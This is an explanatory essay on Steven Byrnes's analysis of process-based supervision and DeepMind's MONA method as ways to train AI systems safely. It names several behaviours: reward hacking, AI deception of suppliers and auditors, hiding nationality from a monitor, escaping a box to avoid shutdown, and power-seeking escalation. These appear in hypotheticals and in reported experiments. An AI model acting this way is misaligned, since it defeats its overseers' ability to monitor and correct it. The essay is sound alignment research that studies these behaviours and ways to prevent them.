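# Steven Byrnes on process-based supervision as a safety method

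## The proposal, and the version of it that Byrnes examines

Process-based supervision is a proposed way of training AI systems: an overseer scores each step the AI suggests by how good it looks beforehand, without seeing how it turns out. In July 2023 the physicist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023), concluded that the method solves one narrow problem, does not keep an AI from acquiring dangerous goals, and may leave a powerful AI unable to do anything significant. He holds the last complaint more strongly than the one about goals. (Byrnes added the final word of the title in 2025, after researchers at Google DeepMind published a formal version of the idea, *MONA* (2025).)

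### How scoring results can reward harm

The method is a form of reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, an AI attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the AI's internal parameters to make what it just did more likely if the score was high and less likely if it was low. After enough rounds, the AI gets good at earning high scores.

Usually the reward is based on the result, such as whether the program passed its tests, the game ended in a win, or the account gained money. This is outcome-based supervision. It is convenient because nobody needs to know how to do the task, only how to tell whether it worked. But the reward applies to everything the AI did along the way, including the parts nobody saw. Researchers call the general problem reward hacking, which *Steve Byrnes's Shortform* defines as getting a high RL reward through strategies that whoever set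 up the reward did not want.

The most important kind of reward hacking here involves power. Money, influence and computing resources help with almost any task, so an AI that picks up a little extra of any of them will tend to score better. Byrnes describes a gradual escalation in which the AI does something mildly problematic in the real world, nobody notices, and training reinforces the behaviour because it helped with the task. The next attempts are bolder, more competent and better hidden, and training reinforces those too. Eventually the developers have an AI that seeks power and can escape their control. Suppose a company scores a purchasing AI on quarterly savings, and the AI happens to send a supplier a misleading email that wins a discount. The savings are real, so the score goes up and training reinforces the deceit, even though nobody decided to reward it.

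### Ought's case for supervising the process

In April 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, the non-profit research group that built the AI research assistant Elicit, set out an alternative in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. They place machine learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, developers tune the whole system at once to improve a final result. At the other, developers break the task into pieces that a person can understand, then directly supervise the reasoning in each piece.

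Stuhlmüller and Byun's example of the outcome end is MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned Go, chess and shogi at expert level without human data. One part of MuZero looks like a model of how the game unfolds, but training tunes all the parts jointly to win, so that part need not represent anything a person would recognise as the dynamics of a game. Their example of the process end is the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers had no record of similar telescopes unfolding in space, but they expected its deployment to work because they understood the plan and the modules. Ought wanted AI to do literature reviews in a similar way. To find out whether iron supplements would help someone, the system would clarify the question, search for papers, check each one for relevance, randomisation and risk of bias, discard those that fail, and synthesise the rest. A person can demonstrate or grade any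 of these steps. Stuhlmüller and Byun think the hard part is reducing a long task to short pieces that each make sense alone.

Their example of a business adviser shows the contrast most plainly. Developers could train an AI to make trades, launch products and hire people, and score it on business returns, which favours actions that look good in hindsight. Or they could train it to imitate actions that look good in foresight to a human supervisor, who would have AI tools to help evaluate them thoroughly. A middle course is to use human judgment to shortlist actions that look about equally good, then choose between them by predicted long-term returns.

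Ought's first reason for preferring foresight is usefulness. Outcome data is difficult or impossible to collect for forecasts that run over decades, for policy, or for research on AI alignment itself, but easy to collect for tasks like keeping people watching videos or persuading them in short conversations. If a field can train AI only on outcomes, its AI will therefore become good at the second group of tasks well before the first.

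The safety argument for process supervision is that every outcome measure is a stand-in for what people care about. If the easiest way to raise the measure is to compromise a sensor or corrupt an institution, a capable enough optimiser will eventually do it. Ought calls process supervision "safety by construction", provided people understand each component's role and have reasons to think the component fills it. This is also why Ought wants to limit the amount of unreadable computation inside any one component. Ought's argument relies heavily on that limit, which Karnofsky's version lacks.

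The final concern is lock-in. Developers who start from a sensible decomposition can nearly always improve any single metric by tuning the whole system end to end, but the parts then lose their separate meanings, and going back is hard. Ought thought a process-based system might also resist such changes by rejecting proposals that would blur its components' roles, but conceded that this effect looked much weaker. In computer vision and language processing, end-to-end systems had already replaced structured ones. Ought therefore considered it urgent to develop the know-how for process-based systems early.

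### Karnofsky's version

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, took up the idea in an August 2022 essay, "How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?" He cited Ought but said he got the idea mainly from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Ought also gives most of the credit for anything new in its post to Christiano and Jonathan Uesato of DeepMind. This common source is part of why people conflate the two versions.

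Karnofsky keeps the contrast between hindsight and foresight but drops most of the task decomposition. Consider an AI whose job is to make money ethically. If the overseer rewards it for making money, it is rewarded for any method that works, including undetected fraud. If the overseer instead rewards plans for looking good before anyone carries them out, stealing gets no reward, and the only thing left to manipulate is the overseer's approval. An AI trained this way may well learn to make its plans look better than they are. Karnofsky bets that this is far less dangerous than learning that covert action in the world is rewarded.

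In *Success without dignity* (March 2023), he wrote that training on outcomes seems stronger in the abstract than process-based supervision, and that it will probably, though not certainly, play a large part in how developers build the most capable AI.

### The same name in mathematics

A separate line of research uses almost the same words for grading the intermediate steps of a mathematical solution. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained two versions of a language model on grade-school word problems, one from final answers alone and the other by imitating complete worked solutions. The answer-trained model got the final answer wrong 23.5% of the time, and the imitation-trained model 22.3%. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 19.8% of the answer-trained model's contained a faulty step, compared with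 11.4% of the imitation-trained model's. In one case, the answer-trained model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the correct answer.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) moved to harder competition-style problems and used about 800,000 human labels on individual steps to train a second model, a reward model, to pick the best of many candidate solutions. The solutions it picked were correct for 78.2% of a 500-problem test set, clearly more than those picked by a reward model trained on final answers. The paper concluded that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, meaning that developers gain capability by using the safer method instead of giving it up, but added that nobody knew how far this would hold outside mathematics.

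Both papers also make the safety argument. Uesato and colleagues argue that if users rate an assistant's individual actions instead of their overall satisfaction, an action earns no extra reward for changing what users will want later, so training does not encourage such changes. But they present this as a motivation that still needs evidence, and arithmetic could not provide it, because a model that only writes out sums has no users to manipulate. Karnofsky's overseer also has to judge a business plan with no answer key, whereas Uesato's annotators had a reference solution and Lightman's labelers had the correct final answer. Lightman and colleagues also departed from Karnofsky's proposal by deliberately not using RL to train the solution-writing model on the step scores. Their result is good evidence that step labels help a grader find correct mathematics, but it provides very little evidence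 about an AI that acts in the world.

The mathematical sense is now the common one, and researchers who use it care mostly about accuracy. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, for example, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) use "process supervision" to mean rewarding a small model whenever a step matches the reference calculation. The model scored 63.73% on school problems, compared with 53.75% when it was rewarded only for answers. Some of this work would count as outcome-based supervision under Karnofsky's definition. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a technique in which a model continues from a given step many times and the step is scored by the share of continuations that reach the known answer, so the score depends entirely on how the step turns out.

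### "Almost a shell game"

Byrnes first thought the proposal missed the point. He explains why with the example of a project to make cheaper lidar, the laser-based distance sensor that some cars use. A person types in the request. The AI thinks for a while and prints "Step 1", which is to list the technical approaches to lidar and what the parts cost. It thinks again and prints "Step 1.1", which is to search every paper and patent on automobile lidar and group them by approach. It then thinks more and prints "Step 1.1.1", and continues in this way. Occasionally, an overseer picks a printout at random, judges how good it is compared with other things the AI might have printed, and uses that judgment as a training signal.

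The attraction is that everyone can apparently see what the AI is doing. If it has just printed Step 1, it is presumably working on Step 1 during its second stretch of thinking. Byrnes answers that this holds only for someone who looks at the printouts and ignores the hidden computation between them. That computation produces each printout, and the training rewards it for printouts that score well. Calling the arrangement "process-based" struck him as "almost a shell game". He also says the pitch mixes up the developers' actual plan, which is to audit and update, with the hope that the printouts will go on looking like sensible lidar research and that nothing else is happening in between. An AI could spend its first stretch of thinking on a scheme to get onto the internet and then, instead of Step 1, print a plea for help to whichever human reads it.

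Byrnes first read the proposal charitably, assuming that the method must somehow restrict the hidden thinking, perhaps by keeping each stretch too short for such a scheme. He allows that this may be roughly what Ought has in mind. After many hours and a comment thread of about 7,000 words, he learned that Karnofsky meant something else.

### What the comment thread settled

Karnofsky begins his side of the exchange, in *All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies*, by conceding that he wrote the relevant part of his essay poorly. He meant that the AI proposes one next step, based on thinking alone, and not that developers should send an AI out to accumulate money, hire analysts and run experiments, and then grade the plan it brings back. The AI may propose hiring researchers, for example, but it may not hire any to come up with that proposal. Most of the time the step then goes ahead, with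 no effect on training. With some probability *p*, the overseers stop, have the AI generate several alternative next steps, examine its reasoning closely, and train it toward the alternative they like best.

Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which he replaced the AI with Rose, a very clever person in a box, and asked what she was trying to do. If she is hostile to her captors, she will spend her thinking time on escape, and grading her proposals won't help. Karnofsky objected that this assumes the conclusion, since a human character already has aims and his proposal is about a kind of training that makes dangerous aims less likely to form. He also warned that Byrnes would be disappointed once they understood each other, because the benefit was "pretty much just that you aren't differentially reinforcing dangerous behavior."

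Byrnes and Karnofsky then disagreed about what counts as a "step". Byrnes asked whether an hour of brainstorming on his couch that ends in a written plan is one step or thousands. He suspected that the word was being used in two senses. It could mean a stretch of work that ends in something people can inspect, or a stretch so short and simple that it leaves no room for scheming. Only the second sense would be reassuring about what the AI does between inspections, and he thought nobody was justified in assuming it without tools for reading the AI's internal state. Karnofsky said he was not relying on the second sense, and that there might well be room for scheming inside a step. He hoped only that unintended behaviour may not appear if training never favours it.

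To Byrnes this sounded like simple boxing, which means keeping the AI unable to affect the outside world while it works. Karnofsky denied that it was about boxing, so Byrnes constructed a case without a box. The AI has unmonitored internet access and the lidar assignment. It searches, reads, and proposes a sensible first step, and the auditors give it a high grade. They don't know that while reading, the AI hacked into a website and took a paywalled textbook on cutting manufacturing costs, which improved the proposal, so their grade rewards the hack. They would have wanted the AI to propose getting the textbook as its first step, but nothing in the training favours that, since the proposal written with the stolen book looks better. Byrnes sees a gradual progression, with no obvious stopping point, from downloading free articles, through using pirate libraries and guessing passwords, to stealing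 money and paying someone to scan a library book. He took the case to show that boxing is essential.

Karnofsky answered that the case does not fit his procedure easily, because his audit compares alternatives that the AI generates on the spot. He said the case would be a problem only if the AI could browse freely and unchecked while generating them, and the overseers could prevent that by having it work without a browser or other tools. He maintained that this still isn't boxing, since the AI's ordinary actions stay unconstrained.

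Byrnes and Karnofsky were close to agreement by then. If the AI writes all the competing proposals without tools, none can score higher because of a theft committed during the writing. A book stolen earlier in the run would be equally available to every proposal, so it would not favor any of them. Both men want the AI to have no access to the world while it produces the work being scored, but they differ over whether to call that a box. Byrnes said he was on board and restated the idea from first principles. Karnofsky said the restatement sounded right and offered a shorter version, in which the AI thinks about what to do next, up to some maximum time, then does it, then repeats. Each stretch of thinking in this version is one auditable step.

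### The procedure

Boxing is the first component of the version that Byrnes evaluates. While the AI thinks, it cannot send data to the internet or talk to anyone, though it may consult a stored copy of the web and keep notes on a scratchpad. Eventually it proposes something that it cannot do inside the box. The proposal may be a suggestion for humans to act on, or an instruction precise enough for a simple script to carry out without AI, such as sending a specific email to an address or typing a specific command on a server.

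An audit can take place at that point. In a small fraction of cases, the overseers freeze everything before the proposal takes effect, evaluate how reasonable it looks, perhaps against a few alternatives from the same starting point, and update the AI based on that evaluation. The AI receives no other training signal.

The update applies only to the AI's thinking since the end of the previous step, a restriction known as myopic training. In ordinary RL over a long task, the work behind step $t$ gets credit for everything that comes later, roughly $r_t + r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + \dots$, where each $r$ is a score and later scores usually count for somewhat less. Here it gets credit only for $a_t$, the audit score of that one proposal. The algorithm treats the AI's earlier proposals, and the world's responses to them, as fixed. Suppose the third step of the lidar project is an email that misleads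 a supplier, and the supplier's reply makes the ninth step look brilliant. A high score for the ninth step then reinforces only the thinking that went into that step, not the thinking behind the email. The email could be rewarded only before it was sent, when an auditor might have read it and asked whether sending it was a good idea.

Process-based supervision in Karnofsky's sense does not require anyone to understand the AI's thinking. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that brainstorms for five hours, with no human able to follow any of it, and then proposes to send an email. This still counts, provided the AI had no internet access or human contact during those hours. Training pushes the AI to use the time well, because better brainstorming makes its proposals look better.

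The AI is also boxed only while it thinks. Auditors review a small share of its proposals, and the rest go ahead. If a script carries them out, then most of the time the AI is sending real emails and running real commands that no person has checked.

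## Whether the method stops training from rewarding harmful behaviour

Byrnes separates two ways in which training could end in an AI that seizes power. One is the gradual escalation described earlier, in which training keeps rewarding small harmful acts that nobody notices. The other is a treacherous turn, in which the AI never does anything of the kind during training and then, without apparent warning, makes a harmful move in pursuit of a long-term goal that nobody meant to give it. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, he treats the two as opposite ends of a spectrum and calls the treacherous turn "very hard" and the gradual escalation "less hard". He thinks process-based supervision solves only the gradual escalation.

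Byrnes argues that harmful behaviour escalates only if a harmful act raises the score through its results. Under process-based supervision, he says, the training signal applies only to the thinking the AI did inside the box, where it could not take money or mislead anyone.

An auditor may still miss a deception, such as the purchasing AI's misleading email, and give the proposal a good score. But a version of the email that deceived the supplier more effectively would score higher only if it also looked better to the auditor.

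### Byrnes's answers to three worries

An AI that breaks out of its box could restart the escalation, but only if an AI with no particular wish to escape got out a little by accident, used the internet to improve its proposal, and earned a higher score for it. Byrnes finds this far-fetched and thinks ordinary computer security could prevent it. He grants that containing an AI that is trying to get out is probably very hard, but considers that a different problem. The distinction is fair, but it limits his conclusion. The method stops training from creating a habit of escape but does little about an AI that already wants to leave.

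He also accepts that the method trains an AI to propose steps that look better than they are. Careful audits reduce this effect but don't eliminate it. Karnofsky argues that a tendency to oversell proposals is not the kind that leads to humans losing control of an AI, and Byrnes tentatively agrees ("Hmm, I think I buy that").

Manipulation of the auditors is the most worrying of the three. Byrnes expects the AI to start by explaining why it proposes a step, which is useful. He then expects the explanations to become more elaborate and subtly manipulative, and to include outright falsehoods where the auditors can't check. He answers that training rewards manipulation only for getting a high score on the current proposal, which still seems to him much less bad than manipulating the auditors into helping the AI escape. That seems right, but most proposals go ahead, and a false assurance that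 a laser is safe for the eyes can injure people even if the AI was only trying to get a high score. When Byrnes says that the method solves the problem, he means that training won't build up a habit of seeking power in the world, not that every rewarded step will be harmless.

### The same idea as MONA

In January 2025, Sebastian Farquhar and six colleagues at Google DeepMind published a method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). On 29 January, Byrnes commented on their announcement, asking whether this was the idea he had learned from Karnofsky. Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, replied that it was (*All of Rohin Shah's Comments + Replies*). Shah thought he had got the idea from Christiano or Christiano's blog posts, and also through Uesato. He had forgotten about Byrnes's post when the paper came out.

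Byrnes was confused partly because the DeepMind researchers contrast MONA with "process supervision", by which they mean the work on mathematical solutions. Shah explains that developers make two separate choices: whether a step's score depends on how the step turns out, and whether training passes later scores back to earlier steps. If a developer grades every step on its own merits but still passes the grades back, an early step earns credit for making later steps look good, which MONA prevents.

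The difference is easiest to see in what each kind of training optimises. Ordinary RL, as described earlier, credits an action with later scores as well as its own. If $r_i$ is the score at step $i$ and $T$ is the last step, it looks for the action

$$a_i=\operatorname{argmax}_{a}\,\mathbb{E}\left[r_i+\gamma r_{i+1}+\dots+\gamma^{T-i}r_T\right]$$

This is the action with the largest expected total, where $\gamma$ sets how heavily later scores count. MONA replaces it with

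$$a_i=\operatorname{argmax}_{a}\left(r_i^{I}+r_i^{A}\right)$$

Here $r_i^I$ is the immediate score and $r_i^A$ is the approval reward, the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. The formula no longer sums future rewards, so any foresight that training instils has to come through the overseer's forecast. Byrnes's single audit score combines both terms, and the DeepMind researchers say that developers need not separate them in practice. A MONA step also ends whenever the environment responds in a way the AI could react to, which matches Byrnes's requirement that the AI be unable to interact with the outside world while it thinks.

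*MONA* includes a theorem about what each kind of AI has a reason to influence. An AI has a "control incentive" on some quantity if it could score higher by controlling that quantity directly. When an ordinary RL agent takes action $a_i$, it has a control incentive on every state and score from then on, $s_i,\dots,s_T$ and $r_i,\dots,r_T$. A MONA agent has one only on $s_i$, $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$. (The state $s_i$ is the one that the action directly affects.)

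The proof uses a diagram in which arrows show what influences what. A control incentive exists wherever a path of arrows runs from the action, through the quantity, to a score that counts for that action. In ordinary RL, such a path reaches every later score:

$$a_i \rightarrow s_i \rightarrow s_{i+1} \rightarrow \dots \rightarrow s_j \rightarrow r_j$$

In MONA, later scores don't count for $a_i$, so no path through a later state leads to anything that matters.

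The theorem follows almost immediately from the objective, so it makes Byrnes's argument precise without adding much independent support. It may be most useful for showing what the MONA agent still has an incentive to influence. This includes $r_i^A$, which the agent could influence by, for example, making a human rater expect good results from a bad action. This is Byrnes's worry about manipulated auditors. Removing an incentive also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because an opening move might look good on its own merits and also happen to set up a later hack. The DeepMind researchers say they therefore cannot prove that MONA rules out any class of multi-step hack, though they consider stumbling on one much less dangerous than optimising for it.

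### The camera and the boxes

The simplest of the three main experiments takes place on a four-by-four grid, where an agent is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per step, with a limit of 50 steps. But a box can block the camera's view, which lets the agent push both boxes into the hole.

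Ordinary RL favours this because it brings more reward, as some illustrative step counts show. If the intended route takes 6 steps, the agent gets 1 − 0.06 = 0.94. If blocking the camera and then scoring twice takes 20 steps, it gets 2 − 0.20 = 1.80. Even a hack that used all 50 steps would get 1.50, more than the intended route ever could. The researchers also kept a second score, hidden from the agent, in which the extra box counts as −1 instead of +1. On that score the 20-step hack gets 1 − 1 − 0.20 = −0.20.

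Under MONA, the agent compares single moves instead of comparing 0.94 with 1.80. The approval reward for a move depends on how valuable the resulting position is to an agent that plays as intended. Suppose, again with illustrative counts, that a push towards the hole leaves 5 steps to go and a push towards the camera leaves 8. The first earns −0.01 + 0.95 = 0.94 and the second earns −0.01 + 0.92 = 0.91. The agent therefore heads for the hole, and the overseer never has to realise that blocking the camera is possible.

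Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, takes the final rates for a small neural network from data DeepMind released. After ordinary RL, the network hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. After training with MONA, it hacked the reward 0.0% of the time and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

To test whether the MONA agent had simply never discovered the hack, the DeepMind researchers started MONA training from an agent that always hacked. It unlearned the hack and learned the intended behaviour in about as many training steps as an agent starting from scratch. This is probably the most relevant gridworld result for Byrnes's claim, since it shows the training signal removing a bad behaviour the agent had already learned.

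In another variation, with less reassuring results, the researchers changed how many boxes the agent needed to block the camera, and training optimised over several moves instead of one. The more boxes the hack required, the more moves training could cover before the agent learned the hack. The protection therefore depends on the shortest available hack taking more moves than training optimises over, and outside a gridworld nobody knows how long the shortest hack is.

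### The experiments with language models

The other two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on tasks with two steps. Ordinary RL and MONA used the same scores at each step. They differed only in whether the score from the second step also counted towards the first.

In the programming task, the model wrote ten tests for a problem described in plain language, then wrote code to pass them. A fixed language model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for whether they covered the problem. The code's score was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at such problems for training to improve it. They admit that this probably affected learning in subtle ways.

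After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary RL was writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked for code to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and submitted a function that returned its input unchanged, while the MONA model's function sorted the list. Across ten runs with different random seeds, ordinary RL got a higher measured score but did worse on good tests that the researchers had held back. Both models tried easy tests during training, but only ordinary RL rewarded writing them, because it gave the test-writing step credit when the code passed in the next step.

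The loan task concerned hidden reasoning. The model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the applicant from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, even an indirect one. The researchers built the data so that the correct answer matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and nationality every time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

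Over five random seeds, the model trained with ordinary RL scored higher than is possible without using nationality, while almost never triggering the monitor. Its summaries carried information about nationality in a form the monitor did not catch. To check this, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, and the model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without nationality, and the same change did not affect its performance.

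The monitor may not have taught the model to hide its reasoning. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the model earned points for mentioning nationality, yet it still concealed nationality. They suspect that the model was already disinclined to mention it before training. The comparison between ordinary RL and MONA is still valid, since both models started with the same inclination, but the accident weakens the evidence that monitoring causes models to hide their reasoning.

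Part of Byrnes's claim is nearly a matter of logic and didn't need experiments on Gemini to establish it. If no credit flows from consequences back to acts, training can't reinforce acts for their consequences. For someone who was unsure about the rest, the experiments showed that ordinary RL does find multi-step hacks in a language model, even with a score at every step, and that cutting the flow of credit is enough to prevent them in these tasks.

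The *MONA* experiments give little evidence of how often such hacks arise elsewhere. The DeepMind researchers describe the language-model tasks in their post on *MONA* as "simple but not toy", but they also worked hard to make hacking appear and be easy to see. They dropped another task, in which two agents bid against each other, after ordinary RL didn't settle on the collusion they had expected and both methods ended in the same honest bidding. None of the tasks involves real money or a network to escape into, and fixed models or formulas took the place of the auditors. Byrnes's answers about escape and manipulation therefore remain untested.

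The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger went further in an exchange with Shah. He thought process-based feedback so obviously prevents problems from long-term optimisation that the experiments would not make developers more likely to use it. He expected them to adopt it anyway once they saw the problems. Shah doubted that they would recognise them, because a company might patch one failure after another without noticing that long-term optimisation caused them all. He also expected a first attempt at MONA to go badly if nobody had practised beforehand, which would make the experiments more valuable as practice than as proof.

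### When the overseer peeks at the outcome

The protection disappears if results affect the approval reward. The DeepMind researchers showed this in the loan task by having a frozen model, which training no longer changed, read the summary and make a loan decision. The score for that decision became the summary's approval reward. The training was still myopic, and the AI gained nothing by cooperating with its own later self, but it could earn more reward by steering the frozen model. Since the "correct" decisions correlated perfectly with nationality, the AI learned to write summaries that let nationality influence the decision.

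Running a plan forward in a simulator gives the AI feedback on which steps lead to high scores, whether or not anyone understands why, even though it looks like diligent auditing. The same is true of the technique from mathematics that scores a step by how often continuations from it reach the known answer. The researchers list ways to construct approval in roughly decreasing order of safety. At the safe end, the overseer asks whether the action would help if she had to finish the task herself. At the other end, she plays the whole task out in the real world and rewards the result, which is ordinary RL.

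Even relying on a forecast can bring the problem back. If the overseer of the loan task consults a prediction market, traders may notice that a summary gives away nationality, correctly predict a high score, and raise the approval reward without the overseer learning why. The auditors in Byrnes's version would face the same problem if they asked their helpers how well a step will score rather than whether it is a good idea.

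Shah would still relax the rule a little. For an AI that operates a computer, he would let the overseer see the immediate result of an action, such as the page that loads after a click, because this seems safe and would catch silly mistakes. Byrnes's auditors, by contrast, judge a step before it is carried out.

Heath replaced the gridworld's perfect approval with a learned version, built from two simple statistical models that predict whether a move belongs to intended or hacking behaviour. His best run showed no hacking, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. He trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most of his configurations only once. He notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so the result leaves open whether MONA stays safe when approval is imperfect. His figures for the original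 contrast come from DeepMind's own data, not full new training runs, so they are not an independent replication.

### Hacks that fit in one step

MONA does not prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming task, the model could skip solving the problem and write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The DeepMind researchers saw this happen in some cases. The penalty for long code, not MONA, made this a poor strategy. MONA also does not stop an AI from learning to tell people what they want to hear, since each flattering reply is rewarded immediately.

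They think the tradeoff is worthwhile, based on two assumptions. The first is that people can judge a single action more easily than a long series, partly because a series can lead the AI into situations no human has seen before. The second is that a single action usually does less damage, and a one-step hack more often produces something useless than something dangerous.

Both assumptions depend on the size of each step. The researchers advise keeping steps safely below the size at which a single one could do unacceptable harm, and concede that for a strongly superhuman AI this may be a severe limit that nobody knows how to set. Byrnes's version has the same problem, because a single short command to a server can have large effects, and the auditor has to judge it without having followed the thinking that produced it.

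## Whether the AI could still acquire dangerous goals

Byrnes grants that process-based supervision won't train an AI into a habit of escape, but this concession doesn't cover an AI that already wants to escape. He thinks the method could produce one by accident through goal misgeneralization, in which an AI learns a goal that fits its training scores but differs from the intended goal in new situations. In the standard example, a game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin. Because the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, the agent learned to run to the right, and its scores did not show the mistake.

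### What long thinking rewards

Byrnes's argument applies only if the AI does a substantial amount of thinking within each step, and he can't say where "substantial" begins. On the rough scale he gives in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, an hour of brainstorming with a giant scratchpad and a stored copy of the internet involves more thinking than a single pass through the language model GPT-4, which involves more than a single pass through its much smaller predecessor GPT-2. If the steps are short enough, he no longer worries about treacherous turns, but he also doesn't expect the AI to do much useful work.

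When steps are long, the auditors score only the proposal, but training strengthens whatever thinking led to it. That thinking can be alien to humans even though the proposal has to make sense to them. An AI will usually produce a better proposal if it sets itself subgoals and plans ahead, invents a new way of brainstorming, or notices what it is confused about and spends its time on that. Imagining in detail how an audit of each possible proposal would go also helps. Byrnes considers this a fairly benign kind of manipulation, but he worries that the skill will carry over to other kinds.

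Developers want an AI to have most of these abilities. But an AI that has all of them needs only a motive to make its next proposal the first step in an irreversible plan.

Byrnes doesn't think that having only ever planned inside its box would naturally stop an AI from planning to affect the world outside. If humans live in a simulation, they have never been rewarded for affecting the world outside it, yet some people speculate about how to manipulate that world. He suspects that many more would if they knew it existed. He isn't sure the analogy helps, and it shows only that such planning is possible. But an AI under Karnofsky's procedure is much less cut off than people in a simulation, because most of its proposals are carried out and it can learn the results before it thinks again.

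### From predicting consequences to caring about them

The missing reason could come from the audits themselves. In one of Byrnes's examples, an AI is deciding what to propose as step 84 of a plan to found a company. Ideally, it would care only about how this proposal would score if someone audited it now. But it can't read the auditor's mind, so it predicts the score from clues. One good clue is whether the step would help the company in the long run, since the auditor is trying to judge the same thing. The clue is imperfect, because the auditor may misjudge what will help and also cares about other matters, such as social norms, but ignoring it would make the AI worse at predicting audits.

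The AI forecasts the long-term consequences of its proposals and uses those forecasts to decide what to propose. Byrnes expects it to end up caring about those consequences, among other things, and expects training to reinforce this because it raises scores. Suppose the step that would help the company most is also the one the auditors like best in 95 of 100 audits. Caring about the company then earns a good score 95 times and a poor one five times, so on balance training strengthens it, even if the AI hides nothing.

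Byrnes concedes that training will push against the AI whenever it gives up points now for the sake of something later. He worries about situations where, for the first time, acting on what the AI cares about would not earn approval. A sufficiently competent AI with foresight can do something very different from anything in its training and succeed on the first attempt. For example, an AI that wants its company to thrive might work out that it could do more for the company by escaping its box, so that nobody could switch it off. An auditor would score that proposal badly, but most proposals go ahead without an audit, and correction after a successful escape would come too late.

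The least certain step in the argument is from using a forecast to wanting what it describes. A bookmaker can forecast who will win a match without caring who wins. Byrnes's answer depends on the kind of AI he expects, actor-critic model-based RL. Such a system predicts the world, learns from past rewards how much to value each prediction, and keeps learning as it works. He puts human learning within a lifetime in the same broad category. If predictions of a thriving company have regularly come before good scores, the system learns to value them, and in this design valuing a prediction is close to wanting it to come true. He also describes the learning as "finders keepers", meaning that when several ways of valuing things fit the history of rewards equally well, the system tends to keep the first one it finds. For an AI built differently, the step from forecasting to wanting would need a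 separate argument.

### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky accepts that goals could go wrong in this way, but thinks it noticeably less likely than trouble from rewarding an AI for pursuing unintended outcomes. The case for this is strong. Once process-based supervision has prevented the gradual escalation, a dangerous goal would have to arise as a by-product of something else, remain compatible with good audit scores, and then lead to competent harmful action by an AI that had never been rewarded for such action. Karnofsky puts significant credence on a future in which attempts to train an AI's internals directly fail and misgeneralized goals cause no problems either. He claims only that this would make the danger highly uncertain instead of a strong default, not that it would make the AI safe.

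Karnofsky suggested to Byrnes that misleading stand-ins for the intended goal may be less of a problem under process-based supervision than under outcome-based supervision. Byrnes says this seems possible, but he thinks it would only make outcome-based supervision the worse of two bad options.

Karnofsky and Byrnes therefore disagree less than they seem to. Karnofsky is comparing two ways of training, and Byrnes doesn't really dispute the comparison. But Byrnes wants a plan that comes with a strong reason to believe the AI won't want to kill him, and a method that lowers the odds by some unknown amount doesn't provide one. In their comment thread, he granted that process-based supervision would help a little even in the futures he expects, but too little to be worth thinking about. He seems to dismiss it too quickly. If developers are going to train powerful AI regardless, and nobody yet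 has the plan Byrnes wants, an unknown reduction in the odds could matter a good deal.

### Imitation or reinforcement

The size of that reduction depends largely on where the AI's abilities come from. Karnofsky hopes that developers can reach transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake society) mostly by training it to imitate human text. His *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023) describes a deliberately simple version of this plan. Developers scale up GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, about a thousandfold and train it on text until it has the raw ability to do a top alignment researcher's work. They then use perhaps ten episodes of RL to get it to act exactly as one particular researcher would. That researcher wouldn't do anything monstrous, so a faithful imitation shouldn't either.

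Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, was about 85% confident that training an AI to do such research would be dangerous, even in this way. He argued that original research requires habits such as removing obstacles, keeping options open and rethinking one's aims. These habits are common in human text and useful for almost any goal. Human text contains much less about how a decent person behaves in a very strange situation, such as having just learned enough to conquer the world. Soares therefore expected the AI to pick up the habits well before it picked up reliable restraint. Karnofsky thinks useful research may need less of this reflection, and that an AI might learn fairly easily to avoid obviously awful acts.

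Byrnes mostly sides with Karnofsky in that dispute, but he attributes the safety to imitation rather than to process-based supervision. If imitation made up 99.999% of the training, he would expect the AI to plan only by human-typical means towards human-typical ends, which don't include a coup against humanity. Long stretches of unreadable thinking, if anything, reduce that safety, because they reward strategies that no human would use.

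Byrnes also doubts that imitation will lead to transformative AI. He expects developers to switch to systems in which RL is far more central. He thinks it is central in people too, who think each thought partly because it is more rewarding than the alternatives. Karnofsky replied that his own argument still works for an AI trained entirely by RL, provided all the RL is process-based, since the training still doesn't reinforce unintended behaviour. That is right, but Byrnes had already granted it, and without imitation Karnofsky loses his best reason for expecting the AI's goals to look human.

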